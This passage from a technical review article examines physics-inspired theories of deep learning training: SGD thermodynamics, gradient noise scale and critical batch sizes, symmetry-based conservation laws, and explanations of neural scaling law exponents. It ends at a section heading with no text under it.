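The extra loss in each direction doesn't depend on the curvature. This is the equipartition theorem from physics, under which each direction with quadratic energy has an average energy of T/2. But if the noise variance is 100 times larger in one direction than in another, so is the temperature. If the loss couples the two directions, energy keeps flowing from the hot one to the cold one, as heat flows along a metal rod with one end in a flame, so the system can settle into a steady state without being in equilibrium.

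Huang and Deng point out that training with SGD in general need not have a Boltzmann description, because the noise varies with direction and depends on the weights and data. Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto argued in 2018 that SGD in deep networks converges to limit cycles, in which the weights keep circulating, whereas in equilibrium they would be equally likely to go around a loop in either direction.

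The uneven noise also changes where training ends up. Many networks have connected surfaces of minima, and at a uniform temperature the weights would wander randomly over such a surface. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) describes a model in which the noise covariance follows the Hessian. In this model, SGD instead moves towards the flattest part of the surface and stabilises around it.

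*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) tests a looser version of the claim, that SGD minimises the loss minus a temperature T times an entropy. In image classifiers, the temperature estimated from the final loss and entropy increased with the learning rate, as expected. But in networks large enough to fit all their training data, the estimated temperature fell during training even when the learning rate was small and fixed. This is probably because the individual gradients vanish as the network fits every example, and so does the noise. In that case, η/B alone can't determine the temperature. The test is weak because the temperature is inferred from the same runs it is meant to explain.

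The SDE is well supported as a description of training paths at moderate batch sizes, but there is little support for the Boltzmann distribution, which requires a kind of noise that SGD doesn't have.

### The gradient noise scale

Linear scaling must fail at some batch size, because a very large batch already gives an almost exact gradient. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived an estimate of where this happens. Their calculation needs no Boltzmann distribution. It asks how much a single step can be expected to lower the loss. To second order, with H as the Hessian and g as the batch gradient,

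expected L(θ − ηg) = L(θ) − η|G|² + ½η² [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

The second term is the gain from moving downhill. The last term is the cost of overshooting on a curved surface, which noise makes worse. The learning rate that minimises the expected loss is

η_best = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

and η_max is the best learning rate for a noiseless gradient. The improvement per step is also its noiseless value divided by (1 + B_noise/B). B_noise is called the gradient noise scale. When B is far below it, doubling the batch doubles both the best learning rate and the progress per step, in agreement with the linear scaling rule. When B is far above it, doubling the batch achieves almost nothing.

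The trade-off between steps and data follows if B_noise stays constant during training. The number of steps S needed to reach a given loss is inversely proportional to the progress per step:

S = S_min (1 + B_noise/B)

where S_min is the number of steps with an exact gradient. The number of examples is E = BS = S_min (B + B_noise), and its smallest possible value, for tiny batches, is E_min = S_min B_noise. Therefore S/S_min − 1 = B_noise/B and E/E_min − 1 = B/B_noise, and multiplying them gives

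(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, which in this model equals B_noise. At that size both brackets equal 1, so training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Suppose that S_min is 10,000 and B_noise is 500, so that E_min is 5 million:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 110,000 | 5.5 million |
| 500 | 20,000 | 10 million |
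| 5,000 | 11,000 | 55 million |

Increasing the batch size from 50 to 500 saves 90,000 steps but uses 4.5 million more examples. A further increase to 5,000 saves only another 9,000 steps and uses another 45 million examples.

Because calculating the Hessian takes a lot of computation, McCandlish and colleagues mostly used a simplified noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², which equals B_noise if the curvature is the same in every direction. Li and colleagues later arrived at the same ratio, multiplied by C², as the limit of linear scaling.

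McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers, image generators, a language model and game-playing agents. They tuned the learning rate separately at each batch size, found the critical batch size by fitting the trade-off curve, and measured the noise scale independently. The noise scale matched the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, while critical batch sizes ranged from 20 for a small image autoencoder to millions for agents playing the video game Dota 2. For the hardest version of Dota, they had only a lower limit on the critical batch size, equal to the batch size used in training. The trade-off formula fitted most training runs well.

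"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" also predicted that the noise scale would grow during training, because the average gradient shrinks while the noise stays roughly constant. The noise scale did grow, often by a factor of ten or more. Few theories of training have made a useful prediction across such different tasks. But the paper's batch size predictions were off by up to a factor of ten, which is a large error for someone choosing a batch size. Its language model was also a single-layer recurrent network, far smaller than the transformers that followed.

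### Critical batch sizes in language models

OpenAI's GPT-3 report cited the noise scale, and other developers used it too. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) checked it against direct measurements on the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a family of open language models. They trained several copies of a saved checkpoint on 2 billion tokens each, using different batch sizes and scaling the learning rate by the square-root rule. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller sizes.

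The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The simplified noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude and, for the 7-billion-parameter model, didn't follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues point to two assumptions that fail in language models: the derivation assumes SGD, whereas the models use Adam, and the simplified formula assumes equal curvature in every direction.

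Their definition is lenient late in training, when the loss may fall by little more than 0.01 over 2 billion tokens at any batch size. But they also tested the result more directly by training a 1-billion-parameter model whose batch size doubled twice, to 4,096 documents, as the measured critical size grew. It reached a slightly lower final loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. If the noise scale had been right, batches that large should have wasted most of the data.

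A separate 2024 fit by Zhang and colleagues supports the larger values. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fitted critical batch size as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For OLMo's budget of 600 billion tokens, this is about 8 million, roughly half of what Merrill and colleagues measured. Some difference is expected, since Zhang and colleagues measured whole runs and Merrill and colleagues measured short stretches. Cai and colleagues used another definition, the largest batch whose final loss is within 0.3% of the best.

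Both sets of measurements suggest that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on the size of the model. That doesn't fit well with the 2018 account, in which McCandlish and colleagues expected models of different sizes to have similar noise scales at equal loss. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same data, so by that account it should have a larger noise scale.

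Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, reported that the trade-off formula itself failed. The formula can be rewritten as E = E_min + B × S_min, so a larger batch should always need more data to reach a given loss. They trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate, with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. The smaller batches needed less data at first, but then the loss curves crossed, and below a certain loss the larger batches needed less.

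This is weaker evidence against the formula than it appears. The derivation assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, but Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout. At a fixed learning rate, a smaller batch is "hotter", so its loss should level off at a higher value, and the curves should cross. The calculation for a single valley already implies a minimum batch size for reaching a given loss, which is one of the two quantities Zhou and colleagues introduce. Their replacement formula fits well, but it has six free parameters for each target loss, while the original has two.

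Their practical test is more convincing. A model whose batch size rose in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens had a lower training loss throughout than one with a constant batch of 4 million. Together with the OLMo result, this supports the 2018 prediction that the useful batch size grows during training, even though the simplified noise scale gives the wrong value. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (November 2026) accordingly uses the noise scale for intuition about where returns start to diminish, not as an exact estimate.

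Even an accurate critical batch size would not be enough to set Adam's learning rate. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate levels off as the batch size B grows. Zhou and colleagues describe a revised formula in which the best rate rises as √B at first, peaks at B_noise and then falls, to 80% of its peak at four times B_noise.

### Thermodynamic accounts of language-model training

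Some recent papers apply more of thermodynamics to training. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model's loss landscape as a steep valley with a river at the bottom. The weights drift slowly down the river while noise bounces them quickly between the valley walls. The bouncing adds a "thermal" loss, which for SGD is the ηs²/(4B) derived above. For a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the thermal loss is proportional to η/√B, consistent with the square-root rule.

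The theory therefore predicts that the final loss should increase linearly with the final learning rate. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and varied the learning rate at the end of the run. Over the higher part of the range, the results followed

loss = 3.145 + 110 × (final learning rate)

The lowest loss came at a final learning rate of about 0.00005 rather than zero. The paper attributes this to the rate decaying too fast for the weights to stay in equilibrium.

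The theory predicts the straight line, but its slope and intercept are both fitted. From the slope, Liu and colleagues infer that the model has about 5 million steep directions, equal to 4% of its parameter count. Because that count comes from the fit, it can't be evidence for the theory. Changing the batch size would be a stricter test. Quadrupling it should halve the slope to 55, with no parameters left to adjust.

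They also derived the best way to lower the learning rate, which is to halve it at once and then reduce it in proportion to 1/(1 + t/t_h), where t is the number of steps since the decay began and t_h depends on the curvature. This schedule did best in a simulated valley with equal curvature in every direction, which confirms the algebra. For language models, they mostly use the result to explain earlier findings that some schedules beat others. Much of the remaining thermodynamics restates facts about training in physical terms. The "first law", for instance, is that the total loss equals the river part plus the valley part.

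Other theories assume that the noise has the properties a thermodynamic description requires. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) derives a Boltzmann distribution, provided that the noise covariance is proportional to the matrix by which the optimizer rescales the gradient. It then uses the distribution to calculate the probability that training ends in a given basin. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) assumes noise that is equal in all directions and calculates the entropy that training produces. In one limit, it derives a force governed by (η/4) times the squared length of the update. For gradient descent, this expression has the same form as a correction for finite step size that David Barrett and Benoit Dherin published in 2020 without using thermodynamics.

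None of these results predicts the loss of a language-model run that was not used in the fitting. Such a test is feasible because, in the theory of Liu and colleagues, the final loss depends mainly on the final learning rate and the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In their experiments, runs with three different peak learning rates fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against that sum. They note that Kairong Luo and colleagues had seen a similar pattern while developing the "multi-power law", an empirical formula that predicts loss curves across learning-rate schedules. To show that the physics helps with prediction, a thermodynamic theory would have to forecast the loss under new schedules more accurately than that formula, or with fewer fitted constants.

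## Symmetries and conserved quantities

Some predictions about training require no data because they follow from the network's architecture. They are based on an idea physicists have used for a century, that continuous symmetries lead to conserved quantities.

In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of a system unchanged. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether published a proof that each continuous symmetry has a corresponding quantity that stays constant, which physicists can identify without solving the equations of motion. A system conserves momentum if its laws are the same in every place, energy if they are the same at all times, and angular momentum if they are the same in every direction.

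### From symmetry to conservation

Suppose that some continuous change of the weights leaves a network's loss exactly as it was. The loss then has no slope in the direction of that change, so the gradient is at right angles to it. Suppose also that this direction is, at every point, the gradient of some function h of the weights. Under gradient flow,

dh/dt = ∇h · dθ/dt = −∇h · ∇L = 0

so h stays constant throughout training.

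A ReLU neuron gives a simple example. Let v be the vector of its incoming weights, including its bias, and u the vector of its outgoing weights. If someone multiplies v by a positive number c and divides u by c, the neuron's contribution to the next layer stays the same, because a ReLU passes positive factors straight through. The loss L(cv, u/c) therefore doesn't depend on c, and its derivative at c = 1 is zero:

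v · ∂L/∂v − u · ∂L/∂u = 0

Gradient flow moves v at the rate −∂L/∂v and u at the rate −∂L/∂u, so the squared lengths change at the rates

d|v|²/dt = −2 v · ∂L/∂v,  d|u|²/dt = −2 u · ∂L/∂u

These two rates are equal by the line above, so |v|² − |u|² never changes. If |v|² starts at 4 and |u|² at 1, then |v|² must be 13 when |u|² reaches 10, whatever the data. The conservation of a² − b² in deep linear networks is the same law with one weight on each side.

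In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) grouped this law with two others. One concerns the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, which stay the same if the same number is added to every score. The other concerns normalisation layers, which cancel out any factor that multiplies all the weights before them.

| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Change that leaves the loss alone | What gradient flow keeps constant |
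|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Before a softmax | Add one number to all the weights leaving an input | The sum of those weights |
| Scale | Before a normalisation layer | Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by c | Their squared length |
| Rescaling | Around a ReLU neuron | Multiply incoming weights by c, divide outgoing ones by c | The difference of their squared lengths |

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, extended the list of conservation laws to the parts of a transformer. An attention head uses its query matrix Q and key matrix K only through the product QᵀK, and gradient flow conserves the whole matrix QQᵀ − KKᵀ. A similar law holds for the head's other two matrices. They proved that a single head has no further laws, but whether this is true for several heads is an open question. Earlier work by the same group showed that two-layer ReLU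 networks generally have exactly one law per hidden neuron. Such a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 5,500 weights (ignoring biases) and 50 conserved quantities.

### How real training breaks the laws

Real training takes finite steps, and usually adds weight decay. Take a neuron before a normalisation layer, with weights w and gradient g. Since g is at right angles to w, each step moves the weights along a tangent to a sphere, and by Pythagoras' theorem they end up slightly further from the centre. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the three quantities change in one step of SGD as follows:

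sum(next) = (1 − ηλ) × sum(now)

|w|²(next) = (1 − ηλ)² |w|² + η²|g|²

(|v|² − |u|²)(next) = (1 − ηλ)² (|v|² − |u|²) + η²(|g_v|² − |g_u|²)

Here g_v and g_u are the parts of the gradient that belong to v and u. The equations are exact and also hold for random batches, because the loss on each batch has the same symmetries as the full loss. Batch noise affects the equations through the squared gradients. Averaged over batches, |g|² is the squared length of the true gradient plus the total noise variance divided by the batch size, so smaller batches lengthen w faster. Noise does not affect the sum before a softmax.

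The second equation describes the balance between growth and decay that mattered in the dispute over μP. The length of w also affects how fast the neuron learns. If the length doubles, the gradient halves, so the same learning rate turns w through about a quarter of the angle. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, concluded from such cases that a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of the training process. They compared normalisation layers to the optimizer RMSProp because large gradients lengthen the weights, which slows later turning.

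### Tests on trained networks

Kunin and colleagues tested their formulas on VGG-16, an image classifier with 18 million weights. They trained it for 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, with batches of 256 and several strengths of weight decay. The formulas cover 12,751 combinations of weights in the version with normalisation layers. Kunin and colleagues fitted no parameters, and in the combinations they plotted, the predicted curves lay almost exactly on the measured ones. They gave no error figure for the match.

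Most of this agreement was guaranteed, because any run that follows the update rule must satisfy the exact equations above. The formulas for the scale and rescaling symmetries also use the squared gradients at every step, which Kunin and colleagues added up during the run they were predicting. The comparison therefore mainly tested their continuous-time approximation to the exact equations.

The translation law predicts each sum in advance from only the starting weights and the training settings. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, each sum should shrink to about 2% of its starting value over the roughly 39,000 steps of the run. With λ = 0.0001, it should shrink to about 68%. The measured sums followed the predicted exponential decay.

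With momentum, the sum obeys the equation of a mass on a spring with friction, in which weight decay acts as the spring. The equation predicts that the sum will decay smoothly towards zero with momentum of 0.9, but overshoot zero and oscillate with 0.99. VGG-16 showed both behaviours at the predicted momentum values.

Marcotte and colleagues later tested the conservation laws on a residual network and on a transformer that classified film reviews. They derived a bound on the drift in the conserved quantities that, for a given number of steps, grows as the square of the learning rate. The measured drift followed this scaling in both networks, including for the query and key matrices of the transformer's first attention head. The residual-network runs lasted only 50 steps, with learning rates of 0.005 or less and no momentum or weight decay.

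They trained the transformer with SGD rather than Adam, the usual choice for language models. Adam breaks the conservation laws even with infinitesimal steps because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose a neuron has a single incoming weight u = 1 and a single outgoing weight v = 2. The symmetry forces their gradients into the ratio 2 to 1, which keeps v² − u² constant under SGD with infinitesimal steps. A simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient moves both weights by the same amount, so v² − u² changes. In numerical calculations for this simplified Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when each layer of the linear network has a single weight. Their analysis also leaves out the transformer's normalisation layers. The laws therefore have little direct bearing on how language models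 train today.

### Drift at the edge of stability

Large learning rates break the rescaling law in a consistent direction. In a network with two weights, loss ½(uv − y)² and imbalance h = u² − v², the third equation above becomes (without weight decay)

h(next) = h(now) × (1 − η²(uv − y)²)

Unless the error is very large, each step taken while some error remains makes the two weights more equal. In the two-weight catapult described earlier, the imbalance roughly halves. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses this case exactly and relates the broken law to the flattening that other researchers had observed.

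Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, calculated the same drift from the central flow. In the two-weight network, the imbalance shrinks while the weights oscillate and then stops changing, usually before it reaches zero. Their formula matched the measured drift in simulations from three random starting points. They also derived versions for matrix factorisation and two-layer ReLU networks, but have not yet worked out how many of the laws still hold in those cases.

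Medeiros (2026) found in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* that the differences between layers' squared norms in larger ReLU networks drifted by less than 0.003% when the steps were very small. With larger steps, the drift grew as a non-integer power of the learning rate.

### How noise selects a solution

Under gradient flow, the balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights always depends on its initial value. Batch noise removes this dependence. Suppose the gradient noise has a total variance of 16 for the incoming weights and 1 for the outgoing ones. By the third equation, this difference makes the incoming weights grow relative to the outgoing ones. If the incoming weights double and the outgoing ones halve, the network computes the same function, but the first variance drops to 4 and the second rises to 4, so the drift stops.

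Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that this holds for a broad class of symmetries. Along each symmetry direction, SGD moves from either side towards a single balance point, which they call a noise equilibrium. This point can lie at infinity, as it does for weights before a normalisation layer when there is no weight decay, and it need not be unique if the noise vanishes.

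The equilibrium can be calculated exactly for a two-layer linear network with noisy labels. SGD ended where the formula predicted, while full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights ended more than a factor of ten away. In a small tanh network, which breaks the formula's assumption of linearity, SGD again agreed well with the formula and gradient descent did not. These experiments are a good test of the theory because nothing was fitted, although the task was artificial and the inputs had only 40 dimensions.

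The exact solution also conflicts with the common belief that SGD prefers flat minima, because the equilibrium can be flatter or sharper than the starting point, depending on the data. *Learning the identity* (2026) cites a later analysis in which label noise that is equally strong in all directions selects the flattest solution.

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) derived a similar condition for the layers of deep ReLU networks. They predict that without weight decay, the average squared gradient becomes equal in every layer, and they compare this to the equal sharing of energy in a gas. With weight decay, the weights settle between equal gradients and equal weight norms. The same condition can be derived without thermodynamics by setting the change to zero in the third equation above. A ReLU network trained on handwritten digits labeled by a teacher network developed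 the predicted balance.

The paper calls conservation-law accounts of SGD "questionable" outside the limit of infinitesimal learning rates. The transformer test is consistent with this because the drift is slow. Its speed is roughly proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so a quantity can be nearly conserved in a short run at a low learning rate but reach equilibrium in a long run.

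Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim in a programme statement, *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*. They hypothesise that the breaking and restoring of symmetries largely determines the order in which networks learn, how complex the learned function becomes and what internal representations form. None of these hypotheses gives a numerical prediction for a realistic network.

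Some of the support is that two events happened at about the same time. In a small network, for example, the loss fell fastest around when pairs of similar neurons became different, as judged by a threshold the researchers chose. But almost any theory of learning would predict this, because similar neurons have to become different before a network can use them for different purposes.

An experiment on an image classifier is more informative. Such networks usually end up with nearly identical representations for all images of a class. When the researchers removed the symmetry under which neurons can swap places, the representations within a class stayed varied. This suggests that the symmetry matters, at least in the network they tested. The researchers also cite a theorem that differently trained networks develop matching representations, but it covers only deep linear networks. They say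 that symmetry may be insufficient without noise or weight decay, that it may be unnecessary for some of the effects, and that something more fundamental may lie behind it.

### What the laws leave out

VGG-16 has 12,751 of these combinations, about 0.07% of its number of weights. More importantly, moving the weights along a symmetry direction by definition leaves the network's function unchanged. The prediction for the sums of weights before the softmax would be the same if every training label were random. Simon and colleagues want a mechanics of learning to describe hidden representations and final weights as well as the training process, and conservation laws alone describe far less than that.

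Conserved quantities can still affect training indirectly. In the two-weight network with a target of 2, every solution has uv = 2 and computes the same function, but the sharpness there is √(h² + 16), where h is again the imbalance u² − v². The largest stable learning rate is 2 divided by the sharpness. Balanced weights have a sharpness of 4 and a limit of 0.5, while h = 10 raises the sharpness to about 10.8 and lowers the limit to about 0.19.

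## Scaling laws and the attempt to derive their exponents

The loss a network reaches depends heavily on its data, unlike the conservation laws. Experimenters found simple formulas for this loss years before anyone could derive one, and theorists have since proposed several incompatible explanations for them.

### The empirical laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the test loss of language models falls as a power law in the number of parameters (weights), the amount of training data and the computation used. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put size and data into one formula, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

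L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the excess loss from limited model size and limited data. All five constants are fitted. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the formula to Hoffmann's data and obtained E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α_N = 0.347 and α_D = 0.367.

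With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 2.53. If both numbers are ten times larger, the loss is 1.82 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 2.13. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires 100 times as much computation.

Developers fit such curves to small models and extrapolate them to decide how to use a large computing budget. Kaplan's fit implies that a developer with ten times more computation should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times more data. Hoffmann's fit increases both by about 3.2 times and led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replication studies have roughly confirmed this rule. Much of the disagreement between the two fits comes from differences in counting. Barkeshli and colleagues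 came close to both results with the same two-layer transformers, depending on whether they counted the embedding parameters.

Extrapolation of this kind is real prediction because a large training run can refute it. But as with Ilse's curve in the invented example at the start, a correct prediction isn't evidence for any theory of where the pattern comes from.

The measured exponents also depend on how the data are fitted, so anyone comparing a theory with a measured exponent has to specify which fit they mean. Kaplan's formula had no constant E and gave α_N = 0.076. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, including the constant nearly doubled the exponent. When they fitted Hoffmann's data separately at each model size, α_D mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6.

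### Four explanations

The main explanations imply different exponents for the excess loss:

| Origin of the power law | Excess loss falls as | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|
| The data lie on a d-dimensional surface | N^(−4/d) | The dimension d |
| Some skills are needed more often than others | N^(−s) and D^(−s/(1+s)) | s, from how fast skill frequencies fall |
| Features share directions | 1/m, where m is the width | How width grows with N |
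| A kernel learns some patterns faster than others | N^(−(a−1)) and t^(−(a−1)/b), where t is training time | a and b, from the target and the kernel |

Photographs of one face have thousands of pixels but vary in only a few independent ways, such as pose and lighting, so they lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a network as approximating a function on such a surface. If N parameters divide a d-dimensional surface into about N patches, each patch has a side proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a linear approximation over a patch is proportional to the side squared. The loss is the square of that error, so it is proportional to N^(−4/d).

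They confirmed the formula in teacher–student networks, where they could vary d and measure it separately from the exponent, and also tested it on image classifiers and language models. For language, the formula gives 53 dimensions if the fitted exponent is 0.076 and about 12 if it is 0.347. It also isn't obvious what manifold a sequence of discrete tokens would lie on.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that a network learns separate skills, or "quanta", such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. It assumes that the k-th most useful skill is needed for a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+s)), and that the network learns the most useful skills first. After the network has learned n skills, the excess loss is proportional to the total frequency of the remaining skills, and therefore to n^(−s). If every skill takes up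 the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so α_N = s. If every skill needs the same number of examples, the last skill learned from a dataset of size D satisfies D × n^(−(1+s)) = constant, so α_D = s/(1+s).

To test this, they built a dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed the assumed power law with s = 0.4. In each task, the network had to determine whether three specific bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The loss fell roughly as N^(−0.4) and D^(−0.29), as predicted. Networks learned each task abruptly, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. This suggests one way smooth scaling laws could coexist with sudden abilities in large models.

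The test on real language was much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, as a stand-in for skills. Group size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of −1.24. They had expected −1.08, based on a loss exponent of 0.083 that they fitted without a constant E and without the largest model. They put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so s could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both Kaplan's exponent and the Chinchilla one, so almost any plausible exponent would have passed the test.

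The relation between the two exponents is a better test because it doesn't require a list of skills. If α_N = 0.347, then α_D should be 0.26, but the Chinchilla refit gives 0.367. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the skills model predicts the model-size exponent well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The assumed power law of skill frequencies has some independent theoretical support. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives it from percolation, the physics of how random links join points into clusters, though in that account networks learn skills gradually and in parallel.

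A space of m dimensions has only m perpendicular directions, but a language model of width m has to represent far more than m words and concepts. It can do so if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied a toy model that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list. When the toy model kept only the most common features, its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When it kept all the features, the squared overlap between two directions was typically about 1/m, and the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

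They then fitted the losses of four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the width-dependent part fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). For the Chinchilla models, in which N grows as m^2.52, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are about two standard errors from the predicted 1, which is fairly good agreement for a rule with no adjustable exponent. In terms of N, the rule gives α_N = 1/2.52 = 0.40, compared with the 0.35 ± 0.02 they used for Chinchilla.

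But the 2.52 comes from how engineers chose to shape their models. The loss must also depend on depth, and Liu and colleagues say they can't predict α_N without knowing how. They also found that the mean squared overlap in the output layers of real models shrinks roughly as 1/m, but this is weak support, because the overlap between random directions would shrink the same way. The theory doesn't predict how the loss depends on the amount of data.

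*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon et al., 2024) and *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette et al., 2024) extended the theory of kernel learning curves by following the loss over training time. Both used linear models with random features so that model size could be varied separately from the data.

In a rough version of the argument, the kernel's eigenvalues fall as k^(−b), and pattern k contributes an amount proportional to k^(−a) to the loss until the model learns it. Learning a pattern takes a time inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so by time t the model has learned about t^(1/b) patterns. The rest contribute a loss proportional to t^(−(a−1)/b). A model with N features can learn only about N patterns, however long it trains, which leaves a loss proportional to N^(−(a−1)). If a and b both equal 1 + s, these exponents equal those of the skills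 model, so measuring an exponent can't distinguish the two theories.

In one of Paquette and colleagues' simulations, the best model size grew as computation to the power 0.51 or 0.53, depending on the fitting method, close to Hoffmann's even split. For a real dataset, though, someone has to estimate a and b under a particular kernel, and language models change their features during training. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) adds changing features to the model and still predicts the loss at any time, model size and batch size. It doesn't predict a language model's exponent from its training text.

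### Power laws from data without any

Most of these explanations, apart from the one based on overlapping directions, start with some regularity in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether such regularity is necessary. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 edges and generated sequences by walking from point to point along randomly chosen edges. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point.

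The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for dataset size. The best exponential fits had mean squared errors about 7 times larger for model size and 24 times larger for dataset size. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence of a power law in the data. The obvious theory of this task, counting how often each point follows each other point, predicts an excess loss proportional to 1/D, an exponent of 1, so it doesn't explain the measured 0.75.

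The data still affect the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on increasingly realistic imitations of English. The model-size exponent was 0.98 for text generated from the frequencies of word pairs, 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for text from a two-layer one. Real text also gave about 0.5 under the same μP settings, but 0.35 under the standard setup. The parameterization mattered about as much as the last steps towards realism. The dataset-size exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout, so a theory based on the data alone may be better able to predict that exponent than the model-size one.

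### Deriving the data exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the data exponent from two measurable properties of text, without fitting any constants to the learning curve. Their theory applies when the model is large enough and trained enough that only the amount of data limits the loss.

The conditional entropy H_n is the uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens. It falls as n grows, because "Paris" is hard to guess after "is" but easy after "the capital of France is". They assume that it falls towards a final value H_∞ as a power law:

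H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other property is how strongly a token correlates with the one n places later. For every pair of tokens, they compared how often the two occur n places apart with how often they would do so by chance. These differences form a large matrix C(n), and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. It too falls as a power law:

‖C(n)‖ ∝ n^(−β)

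A model has to learn these correlations from a finite sample. With D training tokens, random fluctuations in the counts have a size of about 1/√D, so a correlation stands out from the noise only if n^(−β) is larger than about D^(−1/2). This sets a horizon n*, the greatest distance at which the model can make use of earlier tokens:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model predicts as well as anyone could from the tokens within its horizon, its loss is the conditional entropy at n*. Substituting n* into the entropy law gives

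L − H_∞ ∝ (D^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β))

so the data exponent is α_D = γ/(2β).

The assumption most open to doubt is that the model predicts well within its horizon. The remaining errors there shrink as a power of the amount of data, with exponent δ. If δ is smaller than γ/(2β), these errors dominate and the learning curve has exponent δ. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this in shallow networks and kernel methods, because the number of possible contexts grows very rapidly with length.

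They measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

An exponent of 0.185 means that ten times as much data cuts the excess loss by about 35%, since 10^(−0.185) ≈ 0.65. In the theory, the extra data multiply the horizon by 3.7. Halving the excess loss would take about 42 times as much data. For WikiText, ten times as much data cuts the excess loss by about 28%.

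### How the prediction fared

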